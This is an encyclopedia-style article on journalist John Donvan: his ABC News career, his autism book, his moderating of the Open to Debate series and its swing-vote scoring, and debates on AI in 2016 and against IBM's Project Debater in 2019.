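# John Donvan, ABC News correspondent and moderator of Open to Debate

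## From ABC News to the debate stage

John Donvan (born 1955) is an American journalist and author. Since 2008 he has moderated Open to Debate, a nonprofit series of public debates called Intelligence Squared U.S. until 2023. The speakers argue for and against a stated proposition, while Donvan keeps time, questions both sides and stays neutral. By the time he joined the series, he had spent almost three decades in broadcast news, most of them at the American television network ABC. He reported from the Middle East, London and Moscow, covered the Clinton White House and worked for *Nightline*, ABC's late-evening news programme. He has also written a history of autism with the producer Caren Zucker. Artificial intelligence has become a regular subject of the debates, and in 2019 Donvan moderated one in which a computer system, IBM's Project Debater, argued against a person.

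### Foreign correspondent

Donvan graduated from Dartmouth College and then from Columbia University's journalism school. He worked in local television and radio news early in his career, according to the Aspen Ideas Festival, where he has moderated debates. Most of the later dates come from *John Donvan*, ABC News' biography of him. ABC Radio made him a foreign correspondent in 1980, when he was 25. Two years later the network moved him to television to cover Jerusalem, the West Bank and the Arab world. He also ran the Amman bureau, though the biography gives no dates for that posting.

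In 1985 he left for CNN, then a young cable channel, where he was based in London and covered Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He reported live on the American bombing of Libya in 1986, and the New York *Daily News* compared his coverage to the work of Edward R. Murrow, the CBS correspondent famous for his radio broadcasts from London during the Blitz. According to ABC's dates, he worked at CNN between two periods at ABC, though short biographies tend to group the CNN years with the start of his career.

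He rejoined ABC in 1988, first in London and later in Moscow, where he became chief correspondent. He was in Romania in December 1989 when Nicolae Ceaușescu, the country's Communist ruler, was under arrest, and in Red Square two years later on the night the Soviet flag came down. ABC also lists among his stories from abroad the Iran-Iraq War, two royal weddings, the assassination of the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat and the bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut. The last two happened in 1981 and 1983, during his first period at the network. ABC brought him back to New York in 1993, which is consistent with the 13 years as a foreign correspondent he described to Salgado (2015) in *Utne Q&A with John Donvan of Intelligence Squared*.

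There he went on general assignment, covering whatever stories came up. He contributed to *World News Tonight* and the network's magazine programmes, and occasionally anchored *Good Morning America* and the weekend news. In 1994 he made a one-hour documentary on assisted suicide, a subject he returned to as a debate moderator twenty years later. He told Harris (2015), in *How Does a Debate Moderator Work?*, that his subjects had included poverty, race, sport and fashion, and that he thought he had done every kind of story at least two or three times.

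### The White House and *Nightline*

In January 1997, Donvan became ABC's chief White House correspondent, a job that ABC News (2025) described as leading the network's coverage of the president and the administration. He succeeded Brit Hume, who had held the post since 1989 and left for Fox News in December 1996 (Fox News, *Brit Hume's Bio*). Donvan's appointment was reported that same month, so some lists date his term from 1996 and others from 1997. He covered the inquiries into Democratic fund-raising for the 1996 election, known as the campaign finance scandal, and travelled abroad with President Clinton.

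Donvan held the job only briefly before Sam Donaldson took over in 1998. Donvan later talked about a low point in the job in a podcast interview, *A Chat with the 4-Time Emmy Award Winning Journalist*.

In 1998 Donvan joined *Nightline*, a better fit with his later career than his previous post. The programme, then under its long-time anchor Ted Koppel, ran long reports and extended interviews and had only a handful of correspondents. Donvan sometimes sat in for Koppel, and he hosted many of the interviews for *UpClose*, a programme produced by the *Nightline* staff. In 1999 he did a broadcast on genetically modified food, another topic on which he later moderated a debate.

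Donvan covered the Iraq war as a "unilateral", the term reporters used for journalists who travelled on their own. The Pentagon had attached hundreds of other journalists to military units, which gave them transport, protection and a close view of what their unit was doing. Unilaterals could choose where to go and whom to talk to, including Iraqi civilians, but had no soldiers to protect them. The *Chicago Sun-Times* named Donvan one of its ten "War Stars" for this work, and Arizona PBS introduced him years later as best known for war reporting.

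The *Nightline* story "A Different Kind of Boyhood" won him and Zucker an Emmy for the best feature in a regularly scheduled newscast, according to Miami Book Fair's *John Donvan*. Biographies differ on his total number of Emmys. ABC lists two, Penguin Random House's *John Donvan* lists three, and World Science Festival's *John Donvan*, written in 2017, lists four. He probably kept winning them while the older pages stayed online. ABC also lists several Overseas Press Club awards, two CINE Golden Eagles and honours from the National Association of Black Journalists and two other groups.

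Donvan also brought from ABC the habit of keeping his own views out of his work. He told Salgado that he had come up in that tradition, which he thought had since lost ground in journalism. As a moderator, he added, he had found it "easy to pretend to be impartial". By saying "pretend", he acknowledged that he has opinions on the motions, which he had been trained not to show.

### Writing about autism

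Zucker was an ABC producer who had covered presidential campaigns, the Olympics and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Donvan's interest in autism came through his wife, the physician Ranit Mishori. According to Penguin Random House, she grew up in Israel with a brother profoundly affected by autism, and meeting her made Donvan curious about what the condition does to families.

In 2010 he and Zucker profiled Donald Triplett, the first person diagnosed with autism, in "Autism's First Child," an *Atlantic* article that was a finalist for the National Magazine Award. Their book, *In a Different Key: The Story of Autism*, followed in 2016. It covers Leo Kanner, the psychiatrist who diagnosed Triplett; the "refrigerator mother" theory, which blamed autism on emotionally cold mothers; and the question of whether the steep rise in diagnoses amounts to an epidemic.

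The most contested subject in the book is neurodiversity, the view that autism is a natural human difference that society should accommodate instead of trying to cure. Donvan and Zucker pay particular attention to how well this view serves autistic people who need the most care. The dispute is bitter because the people who can argue for acceptance in public seldom need help around the clock, and parents who speak for those who do may not want what their children would want.

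The book was a finalist for the 2017 Pulitzer Prize for general nonfiction, and a documentary film of the same name appeared on PBS. People sometimes mistakenly link the Pulitzer honour to his work at ABC News. In a May 2026 interview for WNYC's *Featuring 'Open to Debate'*, for example, the radio host Brian Lehrer introduced him as a Pulitzer-nominated journalist for ABC News.

### How the debate series began

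The series was the idea of Robert Rosenkranz, a New York financier who ran the insurance company Delphi Financial Group. He told Riley (2011), in *Resolved*, that in the early Clinton years he noticed dinner guests could no longer discuss public policy without resorting to slogans and shouting, which he called the "dinner party problem". He blamed largely commercial incentives. Three national television networks had a strong incentive to offend as few viewers as possible, whereas a hundred cable channels each did better by finding a narrow audience and agreeing with it passionately. People could now follow only media that confirmed what they thought. He wanted an event at which they would have to sit through the other side.

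Rosenkranz asked several organisations to host debates and got disappointing answers. In 2005 his wife, the curator Alexandra Munroe, hired a consultant as a birthday present to him, to survey debate programmes in America and Europe and recommend what to do. According to the Atlas Society's *The Bright Idea*, that report led to his trips to London, where two media men, Jeremy O'Grady and John Gordon, had been running a debate series called Intelligence Squared since 2002. Rosenkranz liked the format, especially that the audience voted before and after the speeches.

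According to *50 Debates*, an anniversary booklet that Donvan helped to write (Wolfe and Donvan, 2011), Rosenkranz bought the American rights on 18 January 2006 and that month brought in Dana Wolfe, a former *Nightline* producer, to build the debate series. Riley puts the purchase a year after the London visit, which would leave very little time before the first debate. Wolfe told Sichel (2014), in *S. Dana Wolfe's Words to the Wise*, that the project started with no website, logo or stationery. The booklet dates the first debate to 27 September 2006, when three speakers on each side debated the motion "We must tolerate a nuclear Iran". Forty public radio stations carried the first season. By February 2007, some 300 people were paying $40 each to attend, O'Keefe (2007) reported in *Intelligence Squared*.

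Rosenkranz was a long-standing donor to conservative organisations such as the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank. He was also the main funder of a series billed as unbiased, and he had a large say in its topics. That invites suspicion of bias, though the line-ups partly allay it. A 2007 debate on domestic surveillance had John Yoo, a former lawyer in George W. Bush's Justice Department, on one side and Nadine Strossen, president of the American Civil Liberties Union, on the other. Balanced panels don't show whether the motions were chosen fairly. Rosenkranz told Riley that he would put on a debate only if both sides had intellectually respectable arguments, but deciding which arguments qualify is itself a matter of judgement.

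### Donvan takes over

The series held eight debates in its first season, each with a different moderator. Robert Siegel of National Public Radio moderated the first and Jeffrey Toobin of *The New Yorker* the second, followed by Judy Woodruff, Bernard Weinraub, Peter Steinfels, Lehrer, Chris Bury and James Harding. Lehrer's debate, held on 14 March 2007 on the motion "Global warming is not a crisis", drew the series' first real national attention.

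Donvan became the regular moderator in 2008. Wolfe and Donvan's booklet has several moderators for each of the first two seasons and then a page for Donvan alone, so he most likely began that autumn, with the third season. The series was outgrowing its 300-seat hall at about the same time, and by 2011 it was filling an 800-seat theatre at New York University.

Wolfe may have recruited Donvan, but this is only a reasonable guess. She did not describe how he got the post when she talked to Sichel and Mediabistro, and neither did he when he talked to Harris and Salgado. Wolfe was a producer at *Nightline* for twelve years and left in 2001, as she told Mediabistro for *Dana Wolfe on Winning an Emmy* (2012), so she and Donvan overlapped there for about three years. The programme's alumni also helped one another. Wolfe heard about her own job from a friend whom she described to Sichel as "a former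 Nightliner", and Bury, who chaired a debate in the first season, was a *Nightline* correspondent. She thought highly of Donvan, too. Asked who writes the moderator's questions, she named him and Koppel as two journalists who do not need anyone to write questions for them.

Donvan drew on both his reporting and his stage experience as a moderator. He told Harris that no topic frightened him because he had reported on nearly all of them. He had also trained at the acting conservatory of the Studio Theatre in Washington and had done improvisation, Shakespeare and comedy, and in 2013 he put on a one-man show, *Lose the Kid*. A debate has no script, and he thought moderating one was closer to improvisation than to anything he had done in a newsroom. He kept working as a journalist while moderating, and was still with ABC in 2015.

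### A new name

Clea Conner, who had edited the anniversary booklet, became the organisation's first chief executive in about 2019. When the series lost its live audiences in the pandemic, Rosenkranz gave her the task of keeping it going, as Donvan recalled on The Speak Good Podcast's *How to Win Your Next Debate* (2021). The series became a weekly public radio programme in August 2022.

The name change is also often dated to 2022, which is a year too early. The publicity firm Shore Fire Media's release about the weekly programme, *Intelligence Squared U.S. Launches Weekly Debate Show on Public Radio* (2022), uses the old name throughout. Shore Fire Media's *Intelligence Squared U.S. Is Becoming "Open to Debate"* (2023) announced the new name on 11 April 2023, and the first episode under it, "Are Men Finished and Should We Help Them?", came out three days later. Older pages on the organisation's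 website are unreliable for dating the change because someone has since edited them to use the new name. One copy there of Sichel's 2014 profile of Wolfe calls the series Open to Debate, and the notice of Conner's appointment has been changed in the same way.

Rosenkranz and Conner cited political polarisation as a reason for the change, and Conner also cited the loss of trust in institutions. They cared most about the word "open". Donvan's statement was more modest. He said that people who argued in good faith might still not agree, but would at least understand their opponents better.

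Conner moved to the board of trustees in January 2026, and Open to Debate appointed Lia Matthow in her place. Matthow had been finding topics and debaters for the series since at least 2015. Rosenkranz remains chairman. Donvan's title is now moderator-in-chief, and Open to Debate's *About Us* page still describes him as an ABC correspondent, though Lehrer spoke of his ABC career in the past tense. He shares the moderating with Nick Gillespie of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Gillian Tett of the *Financial Times*, the geopolitical strategist Xenia Wickett, and the journalist Nayeema Raza, who won a Gracie Award in 2025 for her work as a guest moderator.

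## How Donvan runs a debate and how the winner is decided

Most of Donvan's debates have been Oxford-style, meaning that speakers give timed speeches for and against a motion and the audience votes. In the format he described to Harris, each side had two debaters and the debate lasted about an hour and 45 minutes. The debaters gave uninterrupted opening speeches, then questioned each other and took questions, and finished with short closing speeches. The audience voted before the first speech and again after the last.

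The debate Donvan moderated on 9 March 2016 at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in New York, followed this pattern. Its lopsided result and the awkward wording of its motion, "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence", make it a good test of the scoring. Open to Debate has published the full transcript.

### Preparation

A debate sometimes took six to eight months to prepare, Donvan told Harris. The staff cut a long list of subjects to about 20 and then to about 15, dropping any that were interesting but not really debatable. Then they wrote the motions, and a badly worded one could spoil the debate. Donvan regretted the motion "When it comes to politics, the Internet is closing our minds". The staff had added the opening clause because they couldn't find anyone to argue against the motion without it, and the debaters ended up arguing about what the clause meant. Once the staff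 had booked one debater, they asked that person to suggest a partner and a "worst nightmare" of an opponent.

Donvan spent about 25 hours preparing in the final week before a debate. He read what the debaters had written recently and watched them on YouTube to learn their rhythms, so he would know when they were about to stop talking. He also phoned each team, reminded them that they might lose, and apologised in advance for interrupting.

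### The first vote and the opening speeches

Every seat at the 92nd Street Y had a keypad, with 1 for the motion, 2 against and 3 for undecided. Donvan warned the audience to be careful with the motion "because it's got a negative in it". He told people who distrusted the promise of AI to press 1 and people who trusted it to press 2. The vote was 30 percent for, 41 percent against and 29 percent undecided, but he didn't announce the figures until the end.

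Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, spoke first for the motion. He builds AI algorithms himself and said it would be crazy to deny the promise of the research, but he objected to the story that engineers are creating a new kind of being. He argued that people can measure how well a machine works but not whether it is "intelligent", and that engineering goes wrong without something to measure. He also thought the story hid the people whose work the machines depend on. Translation software, for example, learns from millions of human translators who don't know they are supplying the examples. If companies acknowledged and paid them, he said, much of the unemployment people feared could be avoided.

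Martine Rothblatt, the founder of Sirius Satellite Radio and head of the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, defended AI's boldest promise, that it will replicate the human mind. She said engineers could do this without copying the brain, just as they had achieved flight without copying birds. One use would be a "mental wheelchair" for people with dementia. She expected AI to be friendly because people would select for friendliness, as they already avoid cars that don't brake. Such selection works best for faults that buyers can see in time. Andrew Keen, who spoke next, attacked her idea that a machine could be called good or bad at all.

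Keen, an internet entrepreneur and a critic of Silicon Valley, said he objected to the ideology around the technology, not the technology itself. He compared that ideology to Marx's belief that industry would free people from work. He expected AI to destroy professional jobs while a few companies such as Google owned the machines, and he thought society was nowhere near ready for that.

James Hughes, a sociologist who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, replied that AI was an extension of human intelligence, so distrusting its promise meant distrusting people. He said AI could do routine work, but taxing the rich or creating a basic income "is on us." He added that pessimism in democracies would not stop China or North Korea from using AI.

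### Questions from the moderator and the audience

Donvan opened the middle round by summing up both sides. He said Lanier and Keen saw a self-deluding belief system that threatened expert jobs, and that their opponents saw AI as "no more than a set of tools". The second description fit Hughes better than Rothblatt, though Donvan then mentioned her hope of replicating the mind.

Donvan then put one side's claims to the other. Rothblatt had said people would love their AIs, so Donvan asked Lanier whether they would. Lanier agreed that people warm to artificial characters, but said they lower themselves to make the computer seem smarter, as teachers do when they teach to a test that an algorithm will mark. After Rothblatt compared Keen to someone warning that the printing press would leave scribes with nothing to do, Donvan asked Keen whether he would have opposed the printing press.

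Donvan's most useful question, and one of his shortest, was "Why is it a lie?" He asked it after Hughes had welcomed the end of "wage slavery" and Lanier had said that giving people a basic income while pretending they weren't needed was a lie. Lanier answered that people were still needed, and Donvan pointed out that Hughes was saying the opposite. Lanier then had to back his accusation with a factual claim the audience could weigh, that translation systems need millions of new human translations every day to keep up with events.

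Keen pointed out that his opponents disagreed about jobs: Hughes wanted work to disappear, while Rothblatt promised plenty of new work. Donvan stopped him and asked Hughes whether this was a contradiction. Hughes said it depended on what counted as a job, since aristocrats had occupations without needing to work. Donvan replied that the aristocrats had many serfs, and Hughes said AI would take the serfs' place.

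Donvan interrupts debaters partly because long answers take up too much time. If one debater talks for five minutes, he told Harris, the other side must get five too, and with rebuttals a single point can take 20 minutes. He tries to keep answers to a minute or a minute and a half and to break in when the speaker takes a breath. About 95 percent of the time, the debater yields immediately. If a debater changes the subject after an opponent makes a strong point, Donvan may ask whether the debater is conceding it, he said on The Speak Good Podcast. He told Salgado that he does this because he is "on the debate's side".

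At least once, Donvan couldn't stop an argument by interrupting. In a debate on whether the United Nations should recognise Palestine, two opponents leaned across his lectern shouting at each other and didn't hear him. He walked to the front of the stage, faced them and raised his arms. They stopped, and the audience applauded. He later said he hadn't known what he would do next.

He is strict with audience members too. In 2016 he asked them to keep their questions under 30 seconds and told them not to debate with the debaters. He let all five questioners speak but hurried several along. He interrupted one woman twice before she asked how Hughes could be optimistic about politics after the previous two weeks.

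### Machines out of control

The first audience member to ask a question wanted to know how people could make sure they ended up on the good side of a computer that was smarter than any person and able to replicate itself. Rothblatt said the contrast between humans and AI was false, because a truly intelligent machine would be as human as we are. Lanier compared AI to markets, which can also do things that human planners can't, and said people should treat both as tools, not religions. Neither explained how anyone would control such a machine.

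Donvan returned to the subject near the end of the round. He said that Keen's side had not used the scenario of machines turning on humanity, though serious people believed in it, and he quoted Elon Musk's remark that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Keen mentioned the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written an influential book on the danger. Keen called it absurd to expect conscious robots within five or ten years. It wasn't impossible, he said, but the real issues were jobs and ownership.

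Hughes also thought a catastrophe was a remote possibility, and he wanted to prepare for one with better cybersecurity and the ability to shut off parts of the internet. Lanier said a small group could probably design a self-replicating armed drone in a week-long workshop. He saw no difference between a drone that killed people because it was clever and one that killed them because it was broken, since both were badly engineered. Hughes agreed that the catastrophes would be equal. Donvan said they were in trouble if the debaters had started agreeing, and ended the round.

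Scientific American's *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?* reports that all the debaters thought films about murderous cyborgs did the field a disservice. The winning side had hardly argued that machines would take over, so the eventual vote for distrust is poor evidence that the audience feared a takeover.

### The swing rule

Each debater had two minutes for a closing statement. Lanier warned that people who blame machines give up their own responsibility, and Hughes praised Condorcet, the French mathematician who predicted an end to slavery while hiding from the guillotine. Keen called a life without work a fantasy, and Rothblatt asked the audience to think of AI as an art project. Then the audience voted again.

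| Position | First vote | Second vote | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| For the motion | 30% | 59% | +29 |
| Against the motion | 41% | 30% | −11 |
| Undecided | 29% | 11% | −18 |

Under the swing rule, the side whose share rises most between the two votes wins, even without a majority. Lanier and Keen won because their share rose 29 points while their opponents' share fell 11. They also ended with a majority.

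Lanier and Keen's swing was unusually large. *How To Win At Open To Debate*, an analysis of 119 debates on Open to Debate's website, leaves out undecided voters and compares each side's share of the rest. By that measure, winners gained 10.3 points on average, and the median gain in science and technology debates was 15.3. Lanier and Keen gained 24 points, from about 42 to 66 percent.

Donvan defended the rule to Harris as "not perfect" but the best method the series could find. A single vote at the end would mostly measure the opinions people arrived with. Taking a baseline vote before the debate lets a side win even in front of a hostile crowd. He recalled that Karl Rove, George W. Bush's former adviser, won on Manhattan's liberal Upper West Side while arguing that Bush was not the worst president of the past 50 years.

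In 30 percent of the debates studied in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (2016), the two sides' changes in audience support differed by less than 10 points. Keen's previous debate, on whether smart technology makes people dumb, was the series' first tie. The software could not display a tie, so Donvan announced it from the lectern.

### How the result can mislead

The wording of the motion was an obvious problem in 2016. Rothblatt began her speech by saying she was in favour of the motion that people should trust AI, the reverse of the actual motion. Donvan introduced Keen's closing speech as one against the motion, then corrected himself. An audience member writing for Hughes's institute, IEET, remembered that the double negative had caused confusion and suggested that some people who distrusted AI had first voted against the motion by mistake. Each correction would have counted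 twice, as a loss for one side and a gain for the other. If 10 percent of the audience did this, it would account for half of the 40-point gap. But people who trusted AI could have made the opposite mistake, and their corrections would have reduced the gap.

Even a clear motion can produce a misleading first vote. In *Debate Results*, a losing debater thought a motion on immigration was so radical that many in the New York audience had first voted as "pro-immigration" people and only later understood what it proposed. The debater's side lost 4 points and the other side gained 28.

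Voters can also cheat. Harris told Donvan that she and her friends would vote "undecided" first, whatever they thought, so that their second votes counted as gains for the side they preferred. Donvan said this depressed him and asked what they achieved, except perhaps a press release naming the wrong winner. He assumed too few people did it to matter. The Soho Forum, a debate series with a similar vote, has the same problem. Epstein argued in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that cheats on the two sides tend to cancel each other out.

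Cheating is unlikely to explain the 2016 result. Even if all the undecided voters had secretly supported Lanier and Keen, they would have produced only 29 of the 40 points. Supporters who first voted for the other side would have counted double, but 20 percent of the audience would have had to do this to produce all 40 points.

A subtler problem is that a popular side has fewer people left to win over. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 debates, tracks how individual voters moved between for, against and undecided. In six debates, the losing side had persuaded a larger proportion of both the undecided voters and its opponents' supporters. One was a 2018 debate on the motion that safe spaces are dangerous. The losing side, which argued for the motion, won over 44 percent of its opponents' supporters and lost only 26 percent of its own. But it had started with 57 percent of the audience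 to its opponents' 25 percent, so it gained about 11 percentage points from these switches and lost about 15.

Sides arguing for a motion lost six of the seven debates in which they started with 60 percent support or more, though the sample is small and motions that started out very unpopular showed no matching pattern. Judging by proportions instead would favour the side that starts ahead. The effect of the starting vote was probably minor in 2016, because Lanier and Keen could recruit from 70 percent of the audience and their opponents from 59 percent.

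The audience had also chosen to come. Vice's reporter, who switched from against to for, described it as largely white and middle-aged. In a separate online poll, 87 people voted against the motion and 57 for it, about 60 percent to 40. Vice gave only one set of online figures, so they don't show whether anyone changed their mind, and the 144 volunteers are no more representative than a theatre audience. Still, the poll is consistent with what Donvan tells losing debaters when they complain that the other team stacked the hall, which is that the result reflects "a particular audience on a particular night".

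### Do 32 percent change their minds?

The series stopped voting for a while during the pandemic, when it had no live audiences. Donvan told WNYC in May 2026 that there had been some arguments for debating without a vote, but "we kind of missed the energy" that came from competing for votes. The series also wanted the data back, which he said had shown that much of the time "up to a third" of the audience changed their minds.

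The organisation was more definite in its April 2023 announcement of the new name, which put the average at 32 percent and said these people had changed "from one side to the other". In a December 2025 release, Open to Debate (2025) gave the same figure but said only that they changed their minds, without explaining how it had counted them. The figure probably comes largely from older debates, since it stayed the same after a period without votes.

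The count depends heavily on whether it includes people who started or finished undecided. Assuming the same people voted both times, the 2016 totals show that at least 29 percent of voters changed position. But they don't prove that anyone switched from one side to the other. The totals would be the same if all 29 percent who began undecided had joined Lanier and Keen while 11 percent moved from the other side to undecided.

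In Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern*, Donvan gave fuller figures for a debate on whether Western democracy was threatening suicide. Eight percent of the audience switched from for to against and another 8 percent switched the other way, so the 16 percent who switched sides had no net effect on the result. The undecided share fell from 28 percent to 6, and the voters who left that group decided the winner. If those voters count as having changed their minds, the total is at least 38 percent. In the safe spaces debate, about 26 percent switched sides, and adding the undecided voters who picked a side brings the total to about 39 percent. Two debates aren't enough to establish what the 32 percent average measures, but in both, it is higher than the share who switched sides and lower than the total that includes undecided voters who picked one.

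Clea Conner, the former chief executive, has given different numbers. PCMA's *How to Use Debate to Boost Audience Engagement* reports her saying that 47 percent shifted their opinion on average and another 39 percent "actually changed sides". Taken literally, that leaves only 14 percent who didn't move, so at least one of the figures must mean something else. Without a published method, the 32 percent is best taken as a rough sign that many votes change.

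Audience members who change their vote may not have changed their minds. Donvan told The Speak Good Podcast that he asks audiences to judge which side did the better job, almost regardless of whether it persuaded them. Yet they use their keypads to vote for or against the motion. Some tell him afterwards that they switched because their own team "wasn't very good tonight", and he isn't sure whether they still hold the new view the next day.

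### What Donvan thinks debate is for

Donvan's claims for debate are more modest than those in the organisation's publicity. He told The Speak Good Podcast that debate isn't necessarily the ideal way to find the right policy, and compared it to the Olympics, which give rival countries a way to compete under rules. He said the aim is to show that a mind can be changed, rather than to change it. In a fundraising letter, *I'm Breaking My Neutrality*, he wrote that real debate improves the conversation even when nobody changes sides, and that public discussion increasingly rewards emotional intensity over rigour.

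A common objection is that a debate can make a weak position look as respectable as a strong one. Brian Lehrer raised this concern on WNYC while praising the series for avoiding topics that would pit lies against truth. The series guards against the problem mainly by choosing motions carefully. If the staff choose badly, both sides still get equal time, and the moderator can demand an answer but doesn't rule on who is right. The swing rule could even help a fringe view, since a position that rises from 5 to 15 percent support can win a debate that 80 percent of the audience thinks it lost.

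Donvan says debaters facing an opponent "have to bring reality" or they lose. He also says that charm matters a great deal, and that sidestepping a challenge can persuade an audience without bringing it closer to the truth. But he doesn't think he has ever seen a debater win without a strong argument, and he has seen debaters who offered only a moving personal story do disastrously.

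## The 2019 debate between a person and IBM's computer

Donvan moderated a debate between a person and a computer on 11 February 2019 at the Yerba Buena Center for the Arts in San Francisco. IBM's Project Debater argued for the motion "We should subsidize preschool", and Harish Natarajan argued against it. Natarajan, a 31-year-old British economic consultant, had won the European universities' debating championship and reached the world final. He won the debate under the swing rule, though most of the audience still favoured subsidies at the end.

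### How the match came about

Noam Slonim, a computer scientist at IBM's research laboratory in Israel, suggested a debating machine in February 2011. IBM's Watson had just won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the company had asked thousands of its researchers what to attempt next, according to Benjamin Wallace-Wells's *The Limits of Political Debate* (The New Yorker, 2021). Work began in 2012. In June 2018 the system debated twice before a small audience, winning one debate and nearly tying the other, according to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*. Amer's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* reports that the system won the debate on telemedicine, where nine people changed their minds.

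IBM built the computer and helped put on the event, which Intelligence Squared U.S. announced as a debate "in partnership with IBM". IBM's research director, Dario Gil, told VentureBeat (2019) that the company had been telling Intelligence Squared about the project for years. The debate took place on the eve of IBM's annual conference. At least two journalists attended as IBM's guests and covered the debate in iTnews' *IBM's Project Debater loses live debate to human champion* (2019) and Noted's *Human edges out machine in latest artificial intelligence showdown* (2019).

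IBM chose the topic too, Government Technology reported. In a later slide presentation, *Project Debater*, Slonim explained that his team took the motion from a test set because it offered a good chance of a meaningful debate. The team had never trained the system on that motion. But they knew the system did best on subjects that newspapers had covered at length, so the choice probably helped the machine.

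Both contestants received the motion 15 minutes before they started, and neither could use the internet. Each gave a four-minute opening speech, a four-minute rebuttal and a two-minute closing speech. Scientific American put the audience at about 800, while other counts put it at about 700.

This format left Donvan with much less to do than usual, because it had no round in which the debaters questioned each other or took questions from the hall, where he normally does most of his work. He told the audience that "this truly is a first for us" and, in the full version of his remarks that Amer broadcast, hoped that civil discourse would win as well as the best debater. Davison quotes him announcing that Project Debater "has a gender" and calling it "she", as its makers did, while Amer settled on "it".

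### How the machine built its case

*An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) is IBM's own account of the system. Before any debate, the team loaded about 400 million newspaper articles, split them into sentences and indexed the sentences by their words, the names in them and related Wikipedia topics. Given a motion, the system searched this index for claims that took a clear stand on the motion and for evidence that bore on whether a claim was true. Neural networks ranked the sentences by how likely they were to be relevant arguments, and other software identified which side each one supported.

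Finding evidence is harder than matching words. If the motion is that people should abandon Valentine's Day, a survey in which 62 percent of Canadians called the day a waste of time and money counts as evidence. In another survey, 59 percent of people said that if they were going to end a relationship, they would do it in the days just before Valentine's Day to save money. That survey also mentions Valentine's Day and includes a number, but it has no bearing on the motion.

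The system's second source was a collection of general arguments, mostly written by people. In 2016, a debate champion advising the team pointed out that he would argue about banning alcohol and banning prostitution in much the same way. Anyone opposing a ban can warn of a black market, for example. The software still had to determine when such an argument fitted, since a ban on internet cookies would be unlikely to create a black market.

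To write a speech, the system removed repetitions, grouped similar arguments under themes such as poverty, picked the strongest from each group and fitted them into a template. Across 78 test motions, about 42 percent of the words came from sentences in the newspapers, 27 percent from the general arguments and just under 18 percent from stock phrases.

To prepare for rebuttals, the system listed claims the opponent might make, each with a possible answer. Watson's speech recognition turned the opponent's speech into text, and the software checked the text for those claims. It could therefore answer a point well only if the point resembled one on the list. It also had simple replies for common loaded words such as "harmful".

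Errors at any stage could spoil a speech. Slonim's examples include a system that drifted from physical education to sex education and back, and one that treated a sarcastic remark about climate scientists as evidence. A component that suggested alternatives to the subject of a motion made a reasonable choice in offering adoption instead of surrogacy, but it also offered global cooling as a welcome alternative to global warming.

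### The debate

The machine, a black panel about as tall as a person, opened by telling Natarajan that it suspected he had "never debated a machine". IBM had scripted the greeting and told the audience so. The system composed the rest of the speech, which cited research linking preschool to better school results, better health and less crime, and called support for preschools a duty. It also quoted Gough Whitlam, a former Australian prime minister, without mentioning Australia.

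Natarajan had heard about the 400 million articles and decided not to compete on facts. He accepted that preschool did some good but disputed what followed from that. He argued that governments have limited budgets and that other spending, such as on health care, might help poor children more. He also argued that much of the subsidy would go to middle-class families who already paid for preschool, while some poor families would still be unable to afford it.

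Project Debater answered some of Natarajan's arguments. It said it was not proposing to leave out a suitcase of money for people to help themselves, and asked whether opponents of welfare would prefer to have poor people begging on their doorsteps. But according to TechTarget's *IBM's Project Debater loses debate but shows off AI prowess* (2019), it largely failed to address limited budgets, though Natarajan raised the point several times. This was probably due in part to how the system prepared rebuttals. Its evidence could show that preschool works, but Natarajan had already conceded that. Slonim and colleagues found a similar weakness on a test motion about subsidising athletes, where the system produced many arguments about athletes' health but only partly addressed whether subsidies were a good policy.

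### The votes

Felix's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019) gives the fullest figures. The second figure for undecided voters is what the other two leave over.

| Position | First vote | Second vote | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| For the motion (Project Debater) | 79% | 62% | −17 |
| Against the motion (Natarajan) | 13% | 30% | +17 |
| Undecided | 8% | 8% | 0 |

Since 416 people voted both times, Natarajan's side grew by about 70. The other side lost the same 17 points that his gained, so the totals rule out VentureBeat's description of the result as a draw in which 17 percent had changed their minds on each side.

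The organisers also asked which side had better enriched the audience's knowledge. Fifty-eight percent named Project Debater and 20 percent named Natarajan. Government Technology reversed this result, while Synced (2019) and several others agree with Felix. Slonim told Amer that his team asked this question alongside the vote and that the machine scored significantly higher on it in almost all its debates with people. The question is fair, but it favours a system with a vast store of newspaper articles. Audience members can also feel better informed without having checked anything they heard.

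The swing rule worked strongly against the machine. Slonim and colleagues pointed out that it had only 21 percent of the audience left to win over, while Natarajan had 87 percent. If the two had been equally persuasive, each winning over one in five of the people who didn't already agree with them, the machine would have gained about 4 points and lost about 16, for a net loss of 12. Natarajan would have gained about 17 and lost fewer than 3, for a net gain of about 15, and would have won by 26 points.

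His actual margin was 34 points, so he won under the rules, but the vote is weak evidence that he was much more persuasive. A single vote at the end would have been no better evidence, because 79 percent of the audience agreed with the machine's side before the debate began.

### What reviewers made of it

Most reviewers thought the machine was good at finding material and poor at delivering it. TechTarget complained of a monotone voice and clunky transitions. Noted's reporter, who had a vote, found Natarajan's rebuttals stronger and thought the machine mostly continued with its own case. Carville and Kahn (2019) reported in *IBM’s AI ‘Miss Debater’ Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion* that Slonim sat in the front row, laughing and cringing. In an onstage discussion with Donvan afterwards, Slonim said the machine's rhetorical skills were not yet at Natarajan's level. Natarajan thought its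 command of information could be very powerful if a person used it more subtly.

Chris Reed, a computer scientist at the University of Dundee who was in the audience but had not worked on the project, told Scientific American that the missteps showed how hard debate is. He also called the research "a tour de force of innovative engineering".

In a later test, Slonim and colleagues gave paid reviewers written opening speeches on 78 motions without telling them who or what had produced them. Project Debater's speeches scored well above those of other automatic systems and fairly close to, but below, those of expert debaters. This suggests that delivery was part of the machine's trouble on stage. The other part was answering Natarajan, which the test could not measure because it involved no opponent.

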